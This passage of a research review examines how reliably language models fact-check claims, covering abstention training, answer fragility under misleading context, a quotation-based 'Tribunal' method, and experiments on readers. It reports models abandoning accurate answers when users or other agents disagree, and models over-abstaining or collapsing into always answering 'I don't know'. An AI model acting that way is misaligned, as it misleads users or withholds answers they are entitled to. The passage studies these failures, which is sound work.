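| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 0.74 | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.79 | −0.84 | −0.19 |
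| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | 0.82 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know how uncertain they are but fail to act on it. The first claim is too generous for this exam, though the models' failure to respond to the penalty is much clearer. A program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0, and no model scored higher, even when the rule withheld its low-confidence answers. GPT-5 nano gained the most from the rule, probably because its confidence rarely reached the 91% that a 10-point penalty requires, so nearly all its answers were withheld.

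GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did seem to use its confidence in another experiment. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the adjusted probability of GPT-4o's answer was the best predictor of whether it would decline to answer. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was about 77%. The two results are compatible, because a model could have its own threshold and not move it when the penalty changes. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's internal probability may fit its decisions better than the number it states.

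Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the tests they optimise for, so the more relevant question is what happens when a penalty is part of training. Experiments with small open models show that it can work:

- In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward for "I don't know" cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers to medical exam questions from 32.5% to 10.3%. The model abstained on 41% of the questions, so up to 19 points of that came from questions it would have answered correctly.
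- In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B learned to abstain on 55.2% of one set of questions and 27.5% of another, mostly where it would have been wrong. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.
- *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) comes closest to what Kalai and colleagues propose, because it trains one model to follow different confidence targets. It reports competitive calibration and little loss of general ability.

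The size of the reward for abstaining is hard to set. The reward that made Qwen-3-4B abstain on 41% of the medical questions made another small model, Granite 3.3 2B, abstain on all of them. On open-ended questions, rewarding abstention did not reduce wrong answers, because the models output "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

*KARL* (2026) explains how a model can get stuck abstaining when training compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. Early in training, many hard questions produce only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining scores best. The model may start to abstain on everything before it has found any right answers. All its attempts then get the same score, which leaves it nothing more to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives similar failures mathematically and calls them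 a "dynamical caveat" to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. It suggests a fix similar to an earlier method that rewards a model for right answers and for reporting its confidence accurately.

A model can also abstain too often when fact-checking, as the 27B version of Qwen 3.5 did in the test by Pavlíček and colleagues.

### Why a confident answer can be fragile

When Qwen3-30B is asked who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, it correctly answers "Marcelo Viana" every time. But it changes its answer when it is shown other agents agreeing on a different Brazilian mathematician, Jacob Palis.

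In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that this model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Measured by how often it repeated the same answer, its confidence was 100%. When they added misleading context, it answered only 33.8% of the questions correctly.

They suspected that an answer would be more stable if the model also knew related facts. For 2,000 facts, they wrote an average of about eight related questions each and measured how often a model answered them correctly. The score combines these rates:

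score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is the share of right answers to the original question, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the *m* related questions. Suppose a model always answers the original question correctly, and its rates on four related questions are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The product of those four rates is 0.36, and its fourth root is about 0.77, so the score is about 0.77. If the test had only repeated the original question, the model would have scored 1.

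The researchers then took questions that each model had always answered correctly and compared the 35% with the lowest scores to the 35% with the highest. The table shows accuracy after the model saw one misleading item, either a message from another agent or a passage from a source such as a blog or an academic paper.

| Model | Message: low score | Message: high score | Source: low score | Source: high score |
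|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 74% | 84% | 79% | 87% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% | 82% | 75% | 85% |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 77% | 88% | 78% | 87% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71% | 81% | 80% | 88% |

Related knowledge helps, but even the high-scoring groups lost 11 to 19 points. The drop was much smaller here than in the first experiment, so the 33.8% should not be taken as typical of the effect of a single bad document.

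Accuracy fell further when more agents gave the wrong answer. When every other agent did so, Qwen3's accuracy fell to 62% on low-scoring questions and 81% on high-scoring ones. A single agent that gave the right answer helped considerably. Asking a model to reconsider its answer reduced the loss of accuracy in nearly every test, but having it reason before answering sometimes increased the loss. With misleading sources, Qwen3's accuracy on low-scoring questions fell from 75% to 59% when it reasoned first.

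Changing an answer is sometimes reasonable. Some of the misleading passages were false statements attributed to academic papers, and a model that never changed its answer in response to a paper could not correct its own errors. Other passages contained only true facts about the wrong person. Switching after reading one of these is much harder to defend, because the facts gave the model no reason to change its answer.

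The three readings of confidence all describe a model's response to a particular input. They do not show whether the model would keep its answer if it were given a new document or if a user kept disagreeing. Fact-checking systems constantly add documents to the input, and users often argue back. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models gave up accurate answers about the climate after users challenged them.

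### The same questions every day

Full Fact has since published the first results of the benchmark it was developing when it listed the 39 errors. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which came out in autumn 2026, its staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers scored the answers on five criteria:

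- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot admits uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises when it may be out of date.
- **Consistency:** whether the answer stays materially the same over time and across different wordings.
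- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on matters of democratic importance are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old figures or policies as current. Several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, much as Qwen3-32B did with the maternity grant in Scotland. They varied in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. In a few cases the answers were plainly inconsistent, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer.

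Ten weeks of daily answers are good evidence of how stable a chatbot is on these questions, but 22 questions are too few to estimate how often it is wrong in general. The errors also show the limits of using agreement between repeated answers as a sign of confidence. A user who asked again the next day might notice an inconsistent answer, but the chatbot could repeat an outdated figure or omit an exception for Scotland every time.

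## What makes a model's fact-checks more reliable, and do they help readers?

There are several ways to get a better verdict from a chatbot, each meant to fix a different step of the check. Better evidence is meant to address failures in the search. Asking the same question several times and combining the answers reduces the role of chance in how the model reads the evidence, and a larger model should read it better. Having one model examine another's argument should catch faulty inferences, and ordinary software can catch invented quotations.

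The clearest gains come from giving models better evidence, which raised every model's accuracy in the tests by Usmanova and colleagues and by Rothermel and colleagues. Pavlíček and colleagues compared the other remedies by giving every method the same evidence.

### Size, repetition and roles

The test used 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each came with a fixed packet of passages, usually eight, which mixed the annotators' questions and answers about the claim with similar material written for other claims. The sample had 105 supported claims, 105 refuted ones, 45 with not enough evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence, so a program that always gave the same answer could get at most 35% right.

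The researchers used a single reading by Qwen 3.5 9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters, as the baseline. They compared it with larger models, a vote of five readings by the same model, and a procedure they call a Tribunal, in which models play several roles. In the table, a definite verdict is any verdict other than "not enough evidence", and the number of tokens is a rough measure of cost.

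| Method | Right, of 300 | Definite verdicts | Share of those right | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% | 3,909 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% | 3,585 |
| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone, 9B | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |
| Tribunal alone, 27B | 156 | 153 | 79% | 16,709 |
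| 9B, with Tribunal verdicts substituted | 195 | – | – | about 21,000 |

The 27B model scored lower than the 9B model mainly because it more often declined to decide. One claim was that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque had received eight months in jail. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B model called the omission minor and answered "supported", which matched the reference verdict. The 27B model answered that there was not enough evidence.

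That answer is defensible, because the instructions asked for evidence for the whole claim. The researchers had also developed those instructions with the 9B model, which may have favoured it. The two models did almost equally well on refuted claims, with 74 and 73 right, but the 9B model got 72 of the supported claims right and the 27B model only 44. The sample's mix of labels probably widened the overall gap, since most claims in AVeriTeC as a whole are refuted.

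A newsroom might prefer the larger model, because the 27B model gave 28 wrong definite verdicts and the 9B model gave 50. If a person checks everything the model leaves undecided, fewer errors would get through with the 27B model, but the checker would have more work.

The majority verdict from five readings, each with the passages in a different order, was right on ten more claims than a single reading. The gain of 3.3 percentage points is small, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 6.7, and the vote took about five times as much text. Shuffling the passages matters more than one might expect, since only one of the two methods was right on 8% of the claims.

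### How the Tribunal works

The Tribunal builds a verdict from quotations:

1. One model, the advocate, looks for the best-supported case about the claim. Another, the challenger, looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Both submit findings, each consisting of quotations and a statement that they support or refute the claim.
2. Software checks that every quotation appears word for word in the passage it cites, and discards those that don't.
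3. An auditor reads the claim, the passages and the remaining quotations. It doesn't know who chose a quotation or what it is supposed to show. It decides whether the quoted text shows that the claim is true, that it is false, or neither.
4. Software accepts a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the original one and the finding passes some further rules, for example about dates and figures.
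5. Software derives the verdict. If all the accepted findings point the same way, the claim is supported or refuted. If they point both ways and nothing resolves the disagreement, the evidence is conflicting. If there are no accepted findings, the Tribunal abstains.
6. A last model writes the explanation but cannot change the verdict.

Pavlíček and colleagues tried six ways of assigning models to these roles. On its own, the Tribunal was right on 153 to 164 claims, fewer than the single 9B model. Its definite verdicts were right 77% to 81% of the time, so the problem was mainly that it abstained too often. With the 9B model in every role, it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single model had judged correctly.

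Some abstentions came from rules that were too rigid. For the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. In the version with 27B models, both proposers and the auditor classified the claim as refuted. But the software rejected the finding because a rule required the claim to state the period of any comparison, and this claim mentioned no year.

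The Tribunal was more useful as a second stage. Replacing the single 9B model's verdicts with the Tribunal's wherever the Tribunal gave a definite one raised the total from 186 to 195. This is practically the same as the vote of five, and takes a similar amount of computation. But every version of the Tribunal also overturned six to eight verdicts that the single model had got right.

Unlike a vote, the Tribunal leaves a record of quotations. But in an earlier experiment with web pages, it corrected three of a single model's verdicts, and when the researchers read the reasoning behind those corrections, they found it unsound in two cases.

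The choice of auditor mattered far more than the choice of advocate and challenger. Two Tribunals with the same auditor had the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, regardless of which models proposed the findings. Using an auditor from another company did not make the errors more independent. When Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B judged the claims separately, they were both wrong on 124, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of these, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. At least 87 of the 115 shared verdicts must have been "not enough evidence", which means most of these errors were overly cautious verdicts rather than false conclusions about the claims.

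Other research on debates between models is mixed. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study in which a simple majority vote accounted for most of the improvement credited to debate. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that models acting as moderators leaned towards neutral verdicts. After training on artificial debates, however, the system beat the best methods that don't use debate. Assigning roles may therefore help more when developers train models for them, which Pavlíček and colleagues did not do.

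### Verdicts without the decisive evidence

The run that tested abstention used packets containing only passages written for other claims. The 9B model still gave definite verdicts on 43 of the 300 claims (14%), and the 27B model on 21 (7%). The Tribunal gave definite verdicts on 38 claims with the 9B model in every role, and on 25 with the 27B model as auditor.

Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts matched the reference label, so some of the passages may have been relevant to the claims after all, or the models may have learned the answers during training.

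A genuine quotation can still mislead, as happened with the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about an unrelated news story attributed a statement to "a prank website called React 365". The advocate and the challenger both quoted this as refuting the claim, the software confirmed that the words were in the passage, and the 9B auditor agreed. The Tribunal wrongly returned "refuted" because the number 365 happened to appear in both the claim and the passage.

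Numbers are also hard to check in papers written by AI research agents. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested software that traces figures in such papers back to the results they supposedly came from. A check that only looked for a matching number accepted 87% to 95% of the figures whose source was wrong or missing. About 95% of a stricter check's approvals were correct, but it approved only about a third of the figures that had a proper source. Software can therefore confirm some of a model's evidence, but a person has to check the rest.

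*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, concludes that developers have optimised automated fact-checkers to produce verdicts, and that systems rarely provide the records needed to check those verdicts.

The results for votes and Tribunals come from small open models, compressed to run on one machine and with reasoning switched off. The researchers ran each method once and used annotators' tidy answers as evidence instead of messy web pages. They also included more claims with the two hardest labels than AVeriTeC normally has, which puts the Tribunal at a disadvantage because it almost never returns "conflicting evidence". The methods could rank differently with the leading commercial models of late 2026.

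### The first large experiment on readers

A more accurate verdict is useful only if it helps the reader. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran the first major experiment on this, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 40 real political headlines to 2,159 Americans. The headlines were split evenly between true and false, and between those favourable to Democrats and to Republicans. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it.

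Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to see the headlines alone, with fact-checks by people, with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, or with a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact-check. They measured discernment:

discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

Someone who believes everything scores zero, and so does someone who believes nothing.

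Fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points when everyone had to see them, though that drop could be due to chance, and made almost no difference when people could choose whether to see them. ChatGPT's fact-checks also did not significantly improve discernment in sharing.

ChatGPT's accuracy explains much of this. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. But it called only three of the 20 true headlines true, called four false and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, puts its accuracy at 52% if "unsure" counts as wrong. The human fact-checks were presumably right nearly every time, so the experiment does not show that readers respond worse to a machine than to a person who gives the same verdict.

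Two kinds of answer from ChatGPT did harm. When it labeled a true headline false, readers' belief in the headline fell by about 13 points. When its answer on a false headline was uncertain, belief rose by about 9 points, perhaps because readers had expected it to label false stories as false. The second result rests on only two headlines, so it may not hold for others.

People who chose to see ChatGPT's fact-checks were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones it had correctly called false. These people may have differed from those who chose not to see the fact-checks, so the result doesn't show that the fact-checks misled them.

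### Newer chatbots and clearer benefits

Later experiments found larger benefits. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discuss each headline with a chatbot, and rate their trust again. The chatbots were built on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. The table shows the average change in trust in the two experiments.

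| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a right one raised it, so whether such a chatbot helps readers depends largely on how often it is right. These chatbots were right on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the version and whether the headline was true. In the 2024 experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 had recognised only 15% of the true headlines as true.

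The new chatbots had an advantage because they could look up recent events and were instructed to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. Many of the headlines came from such sites, so the chatbots could often find the answer already published there. People also had to talk to the chatbot before rating a headline again, and some may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it. No comparison group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot.

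The researchers gave the chatbots a left-wing or right-wing slant, but this made little difference. People mostly moved toward the verdict even when the chatbot's politics differed from their own.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues also found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When the researchers revealed which chatbot had written a fact-check, people's responses split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity.

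Tailoring the reply to the reader may help too. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised replies moved 0.35 points towards the right answer, compared with 0.10 in the control group. *Beyond Detection* (2025) tested a system based on debates between models and found that its correct explanations persuaded people about as well as those of human experts. But its wrong explanations could reinforce a false belief even when people also saw an accurate explanation written by a person.

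### Do the benefits last?

Seeing one good fact-check might teach a reader to do the next one alone. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the United States, India and Singapore, using real photographs with false captions. Participants received links to sources, a written explanation, a chatbot that guided them through the check with questions, or no fact-check. The chatbot used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model.

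Only the chatbot significantly improved people's judgement right away. The effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the average person in the chatbot group would do better than about 54% of those without a fact-check. Links, the written explanation and the chatbot all made people slightly less willing to share false claims, by similar amounts.

A week later, the chatbot's advantage had gone, though it is much less clear that using it did lasting harm. Jaidka and colleagues argue that the performance of people who had used it declined relative to the others. Some results within India and Singapore support this, but the decline across all three countries was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.09).

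*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger decline. For a month, 67 people judged whether news pictures and headlines were real or AI-generated, with help from GPT-4o and web search. With help, their accuracy rose by 21% on average. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong, so its mistakes can't explain the decline. However, they compared people with their own earlier scores, so the decline could be due to boredom rather than dependence on the chatbot.

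### AI-written notes on X

These experiments put people in an artificial situation. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested a system on X itself. Users there write Community Notes to correct posts or add context, and rate one another's notes. From November 2025 to January 2026, the system published 1,614 notes, labelled as AI-written. The researchers compared them with 1,332 notes people had written on the same posts.

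Raters on the left, right and centre all found the AI notes more helpful on average than the human ones, though the advantage was smallest on the right. Yet X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Timing probably contributed. X let AI systems write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

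A fact-check can be rated helpful and still be wrong, and the study did not measure what readers believed afterwards. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined notes about health and found that raters often mistook fluent writing for accuracy. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so ratings may overstate their accuracy.

### What can a reader or publisher check?

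The most useful thing to check is the evidence itself. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people verdicts by Qwen 2.5 14B, with the underlying documents one click away, and had them decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Participants named the evidence as their most useful source of information whether the model was right or wrong, but used it less when they also had a written explanation. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment in which a convincing but wrong explanation left readers worse off than no help at all, while the retrieved passages were a safer aid.

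For a reader, this suggests a few steps:

- Open the source and find the passage that is supposed to settle the claim. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened at least one of the links only 22% to 28% of the time.
- Check that the passage is about the same person, place, period and quantity as the claim. A real quotation with a matching number can still be about something else, as with the 365 animals.
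- Treat "unverifiable" as the absence of a verdict. It is no reason to believe the claim more or less than before.
- Don't count a second chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation, especially if it cites the same source.

A publisher can show the decisive passage from the source next to the verdict, so that readers don't have to follow a link. Before publication, software can reject quotations that are not in the source, but an editor still has to decide whether the remaining ones bear on the claim.

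The publisher should also test its system on true claims as well as false ones, since a system that performs well on false headlines can still damage trust in accurate news. It can also remove the decisive evidence from some of the test claims and count how often the system still gives a verdict. Both tests are worth repeating with each model the publisher is considering, because Pavlíček and colleagues found in their comparison that neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its behavior well.
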